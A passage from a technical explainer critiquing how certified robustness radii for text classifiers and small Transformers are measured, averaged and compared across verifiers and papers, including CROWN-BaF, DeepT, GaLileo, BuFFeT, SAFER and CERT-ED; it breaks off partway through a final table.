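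One comparison uses two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. The first always gives the same answer, so its vote is unanimous but wrong on half the inputs. The second classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly. The certificate is computed from a sample of votes, so the mean radius depends on the number of noisy copies.

| Noisy copies per input | Mean radius, same answer every time | Mean radius, 90% right on every input |
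|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice, and beyond 200 copies the useless classifier stays ahead. Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers from leading conferences and found 10 that trained their own models and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the 10 based that claim on the mean alone and did not have better certified accuracy at every radius.

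The steep formula is specific to randomized smoothing, but constant classifiers are a problem for other certification methods too. A text classifier that always predicts "positive" has an infinite exact radius on every favourable review. Any average radius should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy.

### Where the errors go

The area identity counts a misclassified input as zero, and so does the usual definition of average certified radius in work on smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) writes it as a mean over the whole test set, in which each radius is multiplied by 1 if the prediction is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Shi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead average only over correctly classified sentences. The two conventions are related by

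mean with errors as zero = accuracy × mean over correct inputs.

Shi and colleagues' one-layer Yelp model has an accuracy of 91.5%. If their 10 sentences are representative, counting misclassified sentences as having a radius of zero would lower the average radius from 0.483 to about 0.442.

Whether errors are left out or counted as zero doesn't affect the order of two verifiers on the same model, because the accuracy is the same, but it can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model is 95% accurate with a mean radius of 0.20 on correct inputs, and another is 60% accurate with a mean of 0.30. The less accurate model has the higher mean if errors are left out. If errors count as zero, its mean is 0.18 and the more accurate model's is 0.19.

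Liu and colleagues define robustness by the label the model predicts, whether or not that label is correct. A misclassified sentence can therefore have a large certified radius, which only means that changes within that radius will not correct the mistake. Including such sentences could raise the average radius.

Leaving out inputs without a certificate has a stronger effect than leaving out errors. *RRISE* (2026) reports the distribution of radii in two forms, one of which covers only certified inputs. In that form, a method that certifies a few easy inputs at large radii can look excellent. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* compares three methods on a task in which models predict an angle. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, the methods certify accurate predictions for 95%, 39% and 2% of all inputs, but among the inputs each method certifies, nearly 100% of predictions are accurate.

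*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a smoothing method for language models, defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs whose radius is at least δ. If misclassified inputs have a radius of 0, every input passes at δ = 0 and the formula gives 100% instead of the ordinary accuracy, so it needs a separate test for correctness there. The area under the certified accuracy curve is unaffected because a single point has no width.

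### Counting solved instances

Measuring certified accuracy at one chosen radius takes one query per instance, instead of about 15 to find the largest radius, so researchers can test many more inputs. Similarly, each instance in the annual verification contest fixes the network, the set of inputs and a time limit, and tools don't search for the largest ε.

Kaulen and colleagues explain how the 2025 contest ranked tools by the instances they solved. The organisers added up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescaled the total so that the best tool received 100. They then added the scores from all benchmarks. If the best tool solves only 10 of 1,000 instances on a very hard benchmark, a tool that solves 5 scores 50, the same as a tool that solves 450 on an easier benchmark where the best solves 900. Under an alternative scoring scheme, the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions.

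A solved instance can be a proof or a counterexample, so a contest score is not a certified accuracy. In 2025, the entrant SobolBox mainly searched for violations, and its developer described its "robust" answers as unsound. Computers also round numbers when they run a network, which causes problems in borderline cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a new rule for counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Such a counterexample earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof, so two contradictory answers to the same instance can both count as solved.

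Results also depend on the choice of inputs. For the contest's image Transformers, the benchmark's designers removed inputs for which an attack succeeded and inputs that a basic CROWN-like verifier could easily certify. This helps distinguish strong verifiers from one another, but the share of instances solved no longer estimates the share of ordinary test images a verifier can certify. The basic verifier would also score close to zero, because the inputs it could easily certify were removed.

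The sentence-classification benchmark has 1,080 randomly selected instances with a limit of 20 seconds each. That adds up to six hours, the most the contest allows for one benchmark.

### How much 10 or 20 sentences can show

An average over 10 sentences can be far from the average over the whole dataset. The typical size of this gap, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number. Wang and colleagues report a mean radius of 1.58 changed words on 2,000 SST inputs, with a standard deviation of about the same size, so the standard error is about 0.035. With 10 inputs and the same spread, it would be 0.50, almost a third of the mean.

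The share of sentences certified at a given radius is just as uncertain. If a verifier certifies all 10 sentences in a random sample, we can say with 95% confidence only that it would certify at least 74% of such sentences at that radius. If it certifies all 20 in a sample of 20, the lower bound rises to 86%.

Comparing two verifiers on the same instances is easier, because only the differences in radius matter and hard instances are usually hard for both. When one verifier's radii are a thousand times the other's, as with CROWN-BaF and IBP, 10 sentences are plenty. In the example of A and B, the radii differ by 0.1 on average, with a standard error of 0.2, so those four instances are very weak evidence of which verifier has the higher mean on the full dataset.

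Several instances from one sentence give less information than the same number from different sentences. If each sentence supplies m instances, and the radii within a sentence have correlation ρ, then n instances are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Huang and colleagues' 60 Yelp instances, with three per review, this is 60 if ρ is 0, 30 if ρ is 0.5 and 20 if ρ is 1. They do not report the correlation, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that it may be high on SST. On their three-layer model the smallest radius in a sentence is on average 98% of the sentence's mean, so a second position adds almost nothing new. A fair error estimate would resample whole sentences rather than instances.

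Pooling different settings makes a sample look larger still. Huang and colleagues state that their method does better than CROWN-BaF in more than 85% of cases. They appear to have added up the wins of both their verifiers over all models and norms, which gives 849 of 990. Those 990 comparisons involve 110 combinations of sentence and position, from 40 sentences. The share of wins also varies widely, from 42% on the one-layer SST model with ℓ1 distance to 100% on the three-layer Yelp model.

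Using more sentences would reduce random error but not bias from how researchers select them. Shi and colleagues' limit of 32 words excludes longer reviews. In a longer review, an attacker has more positions to choose from, which tends to lower the minimum radius, and the verifier has more products to bound. But each word may also matter less to the prediction, so excluding longer reviews could raise or lower the average radius.

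The length limit also makes results within the same paper harder to compare. On the one-layer Yelp model, the average ℓ2 radius is 0.483 for one changed word and 0.290 for two. The two-word figure comes from sentences of at most 16 words, so the drop reflects both the second changed word and the shorter sentences.

Requiring correct predictions creates a similar problem when researchers compare models. Each model's sample is drawn from the sentences it classifies correctly, which may be only the easier ones for a weaker model. Testing both models on sentences they both classify correctly would remove this difference but leave out the sentences on which they disagree.

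## Comparing certified radii across methods and papers

Papers that introduce a verifier usually argue that it is better than an older one because it certifies larger radii. The argument works when both radii are lower bounds on the same exact radius. It has six premises:

1. Both verifiers analyse the same trained network.
2. They run on the same sentences.
3. They perturb the same word positions.
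4. They measure distance in the same norm, on embeddings of the same scale.
5. Both are sound, and both searches are precise enough to resolve the difference.
6. Both use similar time and memory.

If the network, sentences, positions or norm differ, two certified radii bound different exact radii, and the larger one may come from an easier problem. If only the running time differs, the larger radius shows that one verifier proved more, though it may have taken longer than most users would accept.

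Authors who run both verifiers themselves can make sure most of these premises hold, but a reader who takes one radius from each of two papers usually can't.

### One verifier in different papers

CROWN-BaF is the baseline in several papers, so its radii show how much results vary when the verifier stays the same. Huang and colleagues adopted the datasets, depths and layer widths of Shi and colleagues, but the two papers differ in test sentences and model accuracies. These are the average ℓ2 radii for the baseline with one perturbed word.

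| Dataset | Layers | Shi and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.483 | 0.3065 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.149 | 0.2109 | 1.42 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.072 | 0.1300 | 1.81 |
| SST | 1 | 0.454 | 0.4657 | 1.03 |
| SST | 2 | 0.315 | 0.3291 | 1.04 |
| SST | 3 | 0.173 | 0.2706 | 1.56 |

Huang and colleagues describe their baseline as backward propagation, so they may have run the full backward pass instead of CROWN-BaF's faster combination. The difference probably matters little, since Shi and colleagues got almost the same radii from both methods on their narrow models. Zhang and colleagues' GaLileo paper reports CROWN-BaF averages of 0.125 on Yelp and 0.272 on SST for three-layer models of the same width. These averages are close to Huang and colleagues' figures and well above the original figures.

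These differences are larger than most of the improvements that new verifiers bring. On the three-layer Yelp model, the plane-mixing verifier of Huang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.1415, which is 9% more than the 0.1300 the baseline reached on the same instances. Comparing it with the 0.072 of Shi and colleagues would suggest that the radius had nearly doubled. On the one-layer Yelp model, the new verifier beat the baseline by 5% in the direct test, but its average of 0.3232 is 33% lower than the older figure of 0.483.

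The choice of sentences can account for differences of this size. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN-BaF on one six-layer Yelp model with three groups of 10 sentences. The average ℓ1 radius was 0.018 for sentences of 9 to 16 words, 0.032 for 17 to 24 words and 0.043 for 25 to 32 words. GaLileo's advantage over CROWN-BaF also varied, from 13% in the middle group to 61% in the group with the shortest sentences. None of these experiments isolates the effect of retraining. That would require training several models from different random starts and testing them on the same sentences.

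The choice of positions matters most when several words may change. Shi and colleagues averaged over all pairs of positions, while Zhang and colleagues perturbed the words with the smallest individual radii. On a three-layer SST model, GaLileo's average ℓ2 radius fell from 0.337 for one word to 0.149 for two and 0.047 for five. The radius fell partly because more words were perturbed and partly because they were those with the smallest individual radii, so these results are not comparable with Shi and colleagues' two-word radii.

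### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm always implies one in another norm, but usually a much weaker one. For a change v in an embedding with d coordinates,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁, ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂.

An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, so a proof that the prediction is unchanged throughout the ℓ2 ball also covers that smaller ℓ∞ ball. The embeddings of Shi and colleagues have 256 coordinates, so √d is 16. CROWN-BaF's three average radii on their one-layer Yelp model have these implications.

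| Proved directly | Implied ℓ1 radius | Implied ℓ2 radius | Implied ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.809 in ℓ1 | 1.809 | 0.113 | 0.007 |
| 0.483 in ℓ2 | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.030 |
| 0.043 in ℓ∞ | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The ℓ2 proofs imply an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.030, while the verifier proves 0.043 directly, about 40% more. The conversion must allow for the worst case, in which the margin is equally sensitive to all 256 coordinates. If the verifier's final linear bound has weights w, the ratio of its ℓ2 radius to its ℓ∞ radius is roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 16 when all the weights are equal in magnitude and smaller otherwise. The ratio of the average radii here is about 11.

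The conversion factor also grows with the model's width. With 512 coordinates, which Liu and colleagues used in most of their models, an ℓ2 radius of 0.483 would convert to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.021. Conversion gives a valid guarantee for a user who needs a different norm, but it is a poor way to compare two verifiers, because one that reports only ℓ2 radii would look worse in ℓ∞ than it is.

The inequalities can also expose errors in published tables. Every ℓ2 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so an ℓ∞ certificate is also an ℓ2 certificate for that radius. In the DROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues report DeepT's average radii for SST sentences with several perturbed words as 0.0074 in ℓ∞ and 0.00095 in ℓ2. If both averages cover the same instances, DeepT's ℓ∞ proofs already establish an ℓ2 average of at least 0.0074. The reported ℓ2 figure may be a misprint, or DeepT may have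 done far worse on ℓ2 certification, even though it is the easier task.

### Whether DeepT beats CROWN-BaF

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT, their zonotope verifier, can certify average radii 28 times as large as those of the previous state of the art. Their abstract does not give the network depth, norm or baseline version behind this factor. The *DeepT* code repository provides CROWN-BaF for comparison and mentions a faster variant of DeepT, DeepT-Fast. Experiments with only CROWN-BaF and DeepT-Fast need a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, but the full set needs 24 GB, so the paper's experiments involve at least one more demanding verifier.

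Later authors disagree about whether DeepT proves larger radii. Zhang and colleagues say in the GaLileo paper that it does, though more slowly, while Huang and colleagues say that it is faster but does not prove larger radii.

The DROWN paper, which has the same lead author as GaLileo, contains a direct test on three-layer models with 128 coordinates per embedding.

| Dataset | Words changed | Norm | CROWN-BaF | DeepT | DeepT divided by CROWN-BaF |
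|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | one | ℓ1 | 1.686 | 1.806 | 1.07 |
| SST | one | ℓ2 | 0.328 | 0.330 | 1.01 |
| SST | one | ℓ∞ | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Yelp | one | ℓ1 | 0.573 | 0.427 | 0.75 |
| Yelp | one | ℓ2 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 1.36 |
| Yelp | one | ℓ∞ | 0.015 | 0.024 | 1.60 |
| SST | several | ℓ1 | 0.391 | 0.0097 | 0.02 |
| SST | several | ℓ∞ | 0.0076 | 0.0074 | 0.97 |
| Yelp | several | ℓ1 | 0.101 | 0.0074 | 0.07 |
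| Yelp | several | ℓ2 | 0.025 | 0.0072 | 0.29 |
| Yelp | several | ℓ∞ | 0.0027 | 0.0056 | 2.07 |

The table leaves out the suspect ℓ2 figure for SST. With one changed word, DeepT and CROWN-BaF certify almost the same radii on SST, and which one certifies the larger radius on Yelp depends on the norm. With several changed words, DeepT's radius is much smaller in ℓ1 but twice as large in ℓ∞ on Yelp. For one changed word, DeepT took about 25 seconds per search, while CROWN-BaF took less than 4.

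Even this comparison changes between papers. The GaLileo paper reports an average ℓ1 radius of 0.795 for DeepT on a three-layer Yelp model of the same width, nearly twice the 0.427 in the DROWN paper. DeepT's average is 39% larger than CROWN-BaF's if the higher figure is used and 25% smaller if the lower one is. The averages for CROWN-BaF and GaLileo are identical in the two papers, which suggests that the model and sentences were the same. DeepT's lower radius could be due to a tighter limit on the number of noise symbols or to a separate sample of sentences for DeepT.

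Depth seems to matter far more. The GaLileo paper reports these averages for Yelp models with 128 coordinates.

| Layers | Norm | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | DeepT | DeepT divided by CROWN-BaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ℓ1 | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.795 | 1.4 |
| 3 | ℓ2 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 | 1.4 |
| 3 | ℓ∞ | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| 6 | ℓ1 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.243 | 11 |
| 6 | ℓ2 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 | 16 |
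| 6 | ℓ∞ | 0.00058 | 0.00085 | 0.011 | 19 |

The DeepT figures come from a separate experiment, which may have used different sentences. But the choice of sentences changed CROWN-BaF's average by only a factor of 2.4 on a six-layer model, so it probably doesn't explain a factor of 11 or more. A 28-fold gain is therefore plausible for a deep model but not for a three-layer one.

In the same figures, DeepT's average radii on the six-layer model are 7 to 13 times GaLileo's, though DeepT took about twice as long. This undercuts the GaLileo paper's recommendation, by Zhang and colleagues, to use GaLileo particularly for larger models. Their version of GaLileo for zonotopes does much better on the six-layer model than the standard version and comes close to DeepT.

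The two descriptions of DeepT may also refer to different baselines. Huang and colleagues describe Shi and colleagues' approach as backward propagation. In the original tests, the full backward pass took five to seven times as long as CROWN-BaF. DeepT could be slower but more precise than CROWN-BaF on deep models, and faster but no more precise than the full backward pass. Testing this would require running all three verifiers on the same deep models.

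### Headline gains and typical gains

Authors often quote the largest gain they observed. The table sets these headlines beside other results for the same verifiers.

| Verifier | Quoted gain in radius | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 28 times | 0.75 to 1.6 times CROWN-BaF with three layers and one changed word (DROWN paper) |
| GaLileo | up to 3.24 times | 1.20 times CROWN-BaF or less in half of 60 comparisons |
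| DROWN | up to 4.68 times | 1.65 to 1.70 times the best rival on SST with one changed word |
| o-BuFFeT | up to 3.6 times | about level with CROWN-BaF on one-layer SST |

GaLileo's headline claim doesn't match its results table, where the largest ratio of its certified radii to CROWN-BaF's is 2.91. The table covers 20 models and three norms, with 10 sentences per model. Only four of the 60 ratios exceed 2, all for six-layer Yelp models. The 2.91 is for ℓ1 distance, and on the same model the ratio is 1.89 for ℓ2 and 1.59 for ℓ∞.

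Large ratios tend to occur where the baseline's certified radii are very small. Where the ratio is 2.91, the average radius rose from 0.023 to 0.067, a gain of 0.044. On a three-layer SST model it rose from 1.686 to 1.749, a larger gain of 0.063, but the ratio is only 1.04. Rounding also makes the small ratios imprecise. For ℓ∞ distance on that SST model, Zhang and colleagues report 0.033 and 0.034, so the gain could be anywhere from zero to 6%. Some of GaLileo's advantage may not be real, because the softmax formula printed in the paper is unsound.

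Huang and colleagues report smaller gains. Their mixing verifier raised the average radius in all 18 combinations of model and norm, by 0.3% to 10.3%. Their tangent-plane verifier raised it in 12, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one.

One pair of results, from GaLileo and from Huang and colleagues, is close to comparable. Both papers test three-layer models with 256 coordinates and one changed word, and their baseline ℓ2 averages are similar. GaLileo and the mixing verifier both gained about 3% over the baseline on SST, while on Yelp GaLileo gained 18% and the mixing verifier 9%. But the feed-forward layers have 128 neurons in one paper and 512 in the other, so even this pair can't establish which verifier is tighter.

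Readers also cannot rank two new verifiers by dividing their gains over CROWN-BaF, because each gain may be different on the other paper's models. GaLileo's gain, for example, ranges from 0% to 191%. If o-BuFFeT gained a factor of 3.6 in one paper and GaLileo a factor of 1.2 in another, this would not establish that o-BuFFeT proves three times GaLileo's radius.

Liu and colleagues have the largest sample, with 140 tasks on each of 10 models, all with ℓ1 distance and one changed word. O-BuFFeT's maximum of 3.6 comes from a task with a six-layer model, where r-BuFFeT reached at most 1.8. On TinyBERT, the maximum was about 2.7. Liu and colleagues plot every task but do not state an average gain, so the maxima are the easiest figures to quote. The plots also show that r-BuFFeT does worse than CROWN-BaF on a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT.

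DROWN's maximum ratio of 4.68 is more conservative in one respect, because it compares DROWN with the best of three other methods. In the same case, on Yelp with several changed words and ℓ1 distance, the ratio to CROWN-BaF is 7.9. But DROWN also used about eight or nine times as much memory as CROWN-BaF in the tests with one changed word. Storing two sets of bounds instead of one should only roughly double the memory, so the two programs may differ in other ways that affect the radius.

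A larger radius may also make little difference to the task a user cares about. Zhang and colleagues tested DROWN on 135 SST sentences in which any word could change to one of its synonyms. The older verifiers, CROWN-BaF and GaLileo, each certified 133 sentences, which left almost no room for improvement, and DROWN certified 134.

### A small gain in margin and a large gain in radius

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment at a fixed radius on a three-layer SST model. In it, o-BuFFeT raised the proven lower bound on the margin by an average of 0.463%, the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.182%, and both methods together raised it by 1.610%.

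The margin gain is less than half a percent while radii are up to 3.6 times as large, partly because the first figure is an average over tasks with three layers and the second is a maximum with six. But margin gains and radius gains can also differ greatly on a single task.

Suppose the original margin is 4 and a verifier proves a lower bound of 4 − ε − ε² at radius ε. The ε² term is slack from the products inside attention, and this slack grows roughly with the square of the radius. A second verifier halves the slack and proves 4 − ε − ε²/2.

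| Radius ε | First verifier's bound | Second verifier's bound | Gain in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.76 | 3.78 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 450% |

The first verifier's certified radius is about 1.56 and the second's is exactly 2, a gain of 28%. At a small radius there is little slack to remove, so both verifiers' bounds stay close to the original margin. Near the first verifier's threshold, its bound approaches zero, so the percentage gain in the bound grows without limit.

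A percentage gain in margin therefore means little without the radius at which it was measured, and Liu and colleagues do not give that radius. They also limited o-BuFFeT to 100 optimisation steps in this test. A user who has to cover one particular perturbation size would learn more from the number of tasks that changed from unproved to proved at that size.

### What the extra radius costs

O-BuFFeT's larger radii take far more time to compute than CROWN-BaF's. On the six-layer SST model, O-BuFFeT takes 973.5 seconds per task, compared with 11.4 for CROWN-BaF. On the six-layer Yelp model, it takes 673.4 seconds, compared with 8.1. R-BuFFeT's gains are smaller but take almost no extra computation time.

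CROWN-BaF follows fixed rules and can't use extra time to improve its bounds, but a user with 973 seconds could run several faster verifiers on the same task and keep the largest radius. A comparison at equal running time would set o-BuFFeT against that combination. Liu and colleagues' results show that o-BuFFeT certifies larger radii than one run of CROWN-BaF, but not that it is the best use of the time.

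Running times are as hard to compare across papers as radii. For six-layer SST models with 512 coordinates and ℓ1 distance, CROWN-BaF took 19.7 seconds per word on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card in the GaLileo tests, while Liu and colleagues report 11.4 seconds on two A6000 cards. The ratio of two verifiers' times on the same machine is a better guide, though it can still depend on how well each program uses the hardware.

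### Models that suit the verifier

Most of the radii above describe small Transformers that the researchers trained themselves. Huang and colleagues say they left out larger pretrained models because current verification techniques are limited and they lacked computing resources. They expect their method to have a greater advantage on larger models, but they did not test this. In the DROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute the focus on small models to relaxation errors that build up in deep models, but add that very small models still have practical uses, such as in connected household and industrial devices.

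Researchers also simplify the normalisation layers to make proofs easier, as Liu and colleagues did in their main models. This is reasonable when comparing verifiers, since they all analyse the same altered network. But on Shi and colleagues' one-layer Yelp model, this change alone made the certified ℓ2 radius 25 times as large, so comparing radii from altered and standard models would mostly reflect the effect of the alteration.

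Liu and colleagues came closest to ordinary practice by including the pretrained TinyBERT, but its accuracy on SST was 80.9%, lower than the 82.6% of their own one-layer model. The result shows that their verifiers can handle TinyBERT's architecture, but not that they can certify a model made more accurate by pretraining.

Extra layers brought little benefit on these tasks either.

| Layers | SST accuracy | Yelp accuracy |
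|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.6% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 91.3% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 91.4% |

BuFFeT's gains are largest on the six-layer models, but these are at most half a percentage point more accurate than the one-layer models. Someone who needed a certified sentiment classifier could choose a one-layer model, which CROWN-BaF verifies in a fraction of a second and for which a better verifier adds little. Tighter bounds would matter more on tasks where deeper models are clearly more accurate.

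## Radii counted in changed words or characters

Most of the radii so far measure how far an embedding may move. A radius can also count edits to the text, such as replaced words or mistyped characters. Such a radius is a whole number, uses no norm, and can be understood without knowing the model's embeddings. It still depends on which edits are counted and which replacements are allowed for each word.

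### What the number counts

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so it covers only substitutions. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Either can be measured in words or characters. "The plot was not good" and "The plot was good" are one edit apart in words and four in characters, including a space.

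A certificate for word edits also covers some character edits. A typo inside a word counts as one word edit, and adding or removing a space counts as two because it splits a word or joins two. So a certificate for any two word edits covers every single-character edit.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines the radius as the largest whole number r for which the classifier correctly labels every text with at most r words replaced, where each position has a list of allowed replacements. Sun and Ruan's TextVerifier instead reports the number of replaced words in the nearest text that flips the label. If that text has three replaced words, the radius is 2 under the first definition and 3 under the second. The two always differ by one, which is a large difference when typical radii are 1 or 2.

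### Certificates without a radius

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word at once, each with any word from a list of similar ones. The median IMDB film review has 10³¹ such variants, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. A certificate has to cover all of a text's variants, so there is no radius to search for, and results can give only the share of texts that pass.

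To verify so many variants together, Jia and colleagues enclose each word and its listed synonyms in a box. In every coordinate, the box runs from the lowest value among these words' embeddings to the highest. Suppose a word's embedding is (0, 0) and its two synonyms are at (1, 0.2) and (0.4, 1). The box then runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates and includes points such as (1, 1) that are not the embedding of any of these words. IBP carries the boxes through the network. Its bounds are loose on ordinary networks, so Jia and colleagues train theirs to keep the bounds tight. They also add a trainable layer before the boxes, so that training can move synonyms' embeddings to fit a box more closely.

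The resulting models reached 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Normally trained models reached 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI. The attack searches for harmful substitutions and can miss some, so the share of texts that withstand every substitution may be lower.

During training, Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word by a factor ε, which they raise from 0 to 1. A search for the largest provable box could vary the same factor, but it would behave differently from a count of changed words. At ε = 0.9, the box in the example runs from 0 to 0.9, and both synonyms lie outside it. Any synonym that sets an edge of the box drops out as soon as ε falls below 1, so a certificate at 0.9 may cover no replacement at all. If the largest provable ε is above 1, it shows how much the box can grow beyond its full size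 before the proof fails. The size of the box at a given ε also depends on the word's synonyms. It is large if they are distant and zero if there are none.

### Testing every variant

TextVerifier runs the classifier on every possible text, which works only for a small number of edits. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how fast the number of texts grows. In their character experiments, each letter could change to one neighbouring letter on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all.

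The table shows the largest number of texts to test for any one input, including the original. AG News is a collection of news items sorted into four topics.

| Edits allowed | SST, synonyms | SST, typos | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | about 62 million |

The last figure follows from the 721 changeable letters in the longest AG News text. The 2019 study stopped at two typos on that dataset because testing three was not feasible.

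A standard attack can fail to find typos that change a model's prediction. One SST model trained on adversarial examples kept 74.9% accuracy under an attack limited to three typos, but when Huang and colleagues tested every allowed combination of typos, only 25.8% of the sentences kept their correct label. An upper bound on the radius from such an attack would often be far too high.

The same study also offers a way to avoid the enumeration, which is to use IBP to bound the network's output over a convex hull. Let x be the original text's list of embeddings and let p be the list for a text with one edit. For every such p, take the point x + δ(p − x), which lies δ times as far from x in the same direction. The convex hull of these points and x is the set of all their weighted averages. A text with δ edits at different positions is the average of δ of these points, so the hull contains every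 text with up to δ edits. A box around the same texts would be too large, because it would also contain texts in which every word has changed.

This certificate works mainly for networks that were trained with it. A character model trained this way kept its correct label on 73.1% of SST sentences under any three typos, compared with 10.3% for a normally trained model. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was lower, at 74.2% compared with 79.8% for the normally trained model. The method needs only two passes through most of the network, whatever δ is, but the first layer has to process separately every text that is one edit away from the original.

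Yang and colleagues enumerate substitutions, with up to five synonyms per word. A text of n words with v synonyms each has at most about (nv)ʳ variants within radius r. For a fixed r, the number of variants grows polynomially with the length of the text, but each additional substitution multiplies it by up to nv. The table gives the share of instances on which no combination of substitutions changed BERT's prediction. MR contains single sentences from film reviews.

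| Dataset | Average words | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| IMDB | 215 | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not tested |
| SNLI | 8 | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

For whole-number radii, the area under the certified-accuracy curve is the sum of the certified accuracies in a table row. On MR, the mean radius is 2.16 if radii above 4 count as 4.

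The SNLI result, 6.42% before rounding, looks like a sign of extreme fragility, but the texts are very short. Four replacements change half of an eight-word sentence. The running times also suggest that the sentences that passed had few replaceable words. With eight replaceable words and five synonyms each, a proof at r = 4 requires 51,490 runs of BERT, yet the successful proofs took 0.04 seconds on average. If a sentence has only one or two replaceable words, "any four substitutions" means just those one or two. (The percentage also cannot be a share of the 200 instances that Yang and colleagues say they sampled, since it isn't a multiple of 0.5%.)

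On IMDB, the obstacle is time. Each successful proof at r = 3 took an average of 6,448 seconds, or nearly two hours.

Most edits to a text can be harmless even when its radius is small. Yang and colleagues changed the predicted label of 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they attacked, replacing about 4.5 words on average. They then replaced up to a quarter of the words in each text at random. For 90.66% of the reviews, BERT kept the correct label in more than nine out of ten random variants.

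### Letting altered copies vote

Randomized smoothing avoids the enumeration by certifying a vote over altered copies of the text instead of the network itself. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes each copy by replacing every word with a random one from its pool of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the pool changes too, but the old and new pools overlap. The certificate follows from the size of this overlap.

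1. For each word, let q be the share of its pool that also belongs to the pool of a synonym. Use the synonym with the smallest overlap. A word and its synonyms have pools of equal size.
2. Suppose the attacker replaces R words. The copies that both texts can produce make up a share Q of all possible copies of each, where Q is the product of the R values of q.
3. All copies of a text are equally likely, so the shared copies contribute the same votes to both texts.
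4. The remaining copies, a share of 1 − Q, could all vote differently. So no class gains or loses more than 1 − Q of the vote.
5. The correct class may lose this much while its closest rival gains as much. The prediction is safe if the original lead is greater than 2(1 − Q).

Suppose q is 0.95 for every word and the correct class wins by 90% to 10%, a lead of 0.8. The certificate holds for R changed words as long as 0.95ᴿ is above 0.6, so the radius is 9 words. A unanimous vote would raise it only to 13. Ye and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible from the vote shares alone.

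SAFER reports no radius because the attacker in its experiments could replace every word. Reviews with hundreds of words would fail this test if q were 0.95 for every word. They can pass because SAFER groups words that are synonyms, synonyms of synonyms and so on, and if a group has no more than 100 words, it uses the whole group as the pool of each member. Then q is 1, and swapping one member for another doesn't affect the vote.

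Larger pools complete more groups but also blur the text more. The table shows the effect for a convolutional network on IMDB.

| Largest pool | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. Without the vote, an attack cut BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%.

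There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so Ye and colleagues sample 5,000 and accept a 1% chance of error. To allow for sampling error, they subtract a safety margin from the observed lead. With two classes, this margin is about 0.046.

### From votes to edit distance

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, use a vote to certify edit distance. Each copy of the text drops every word independently with probability p. Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. If a copy happens to drop all r of them, nothing of the attack is left, and this happens with probability pʳ. This probability takes the place of Q in the argument above, so the prediction is safe when the lead exceeds 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r gives

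certified radius = log_p(1 − lead/2), rounded down.

The CERT-ED paper proves that the same formula holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions, so protecting against the two extra kinds of edit does not reduce the radius.

The formula also limits the radius to log_p(½), even when the vote is unanimous. This limit depends only on the deletion rate. The table compares it with the median radii on IMDB and on a collection of spam and ordinary emails.

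| Deletion rate | Ceiling | IMDB accuracy | IMDB median radius | Spam accuracy | Spam median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.3% | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
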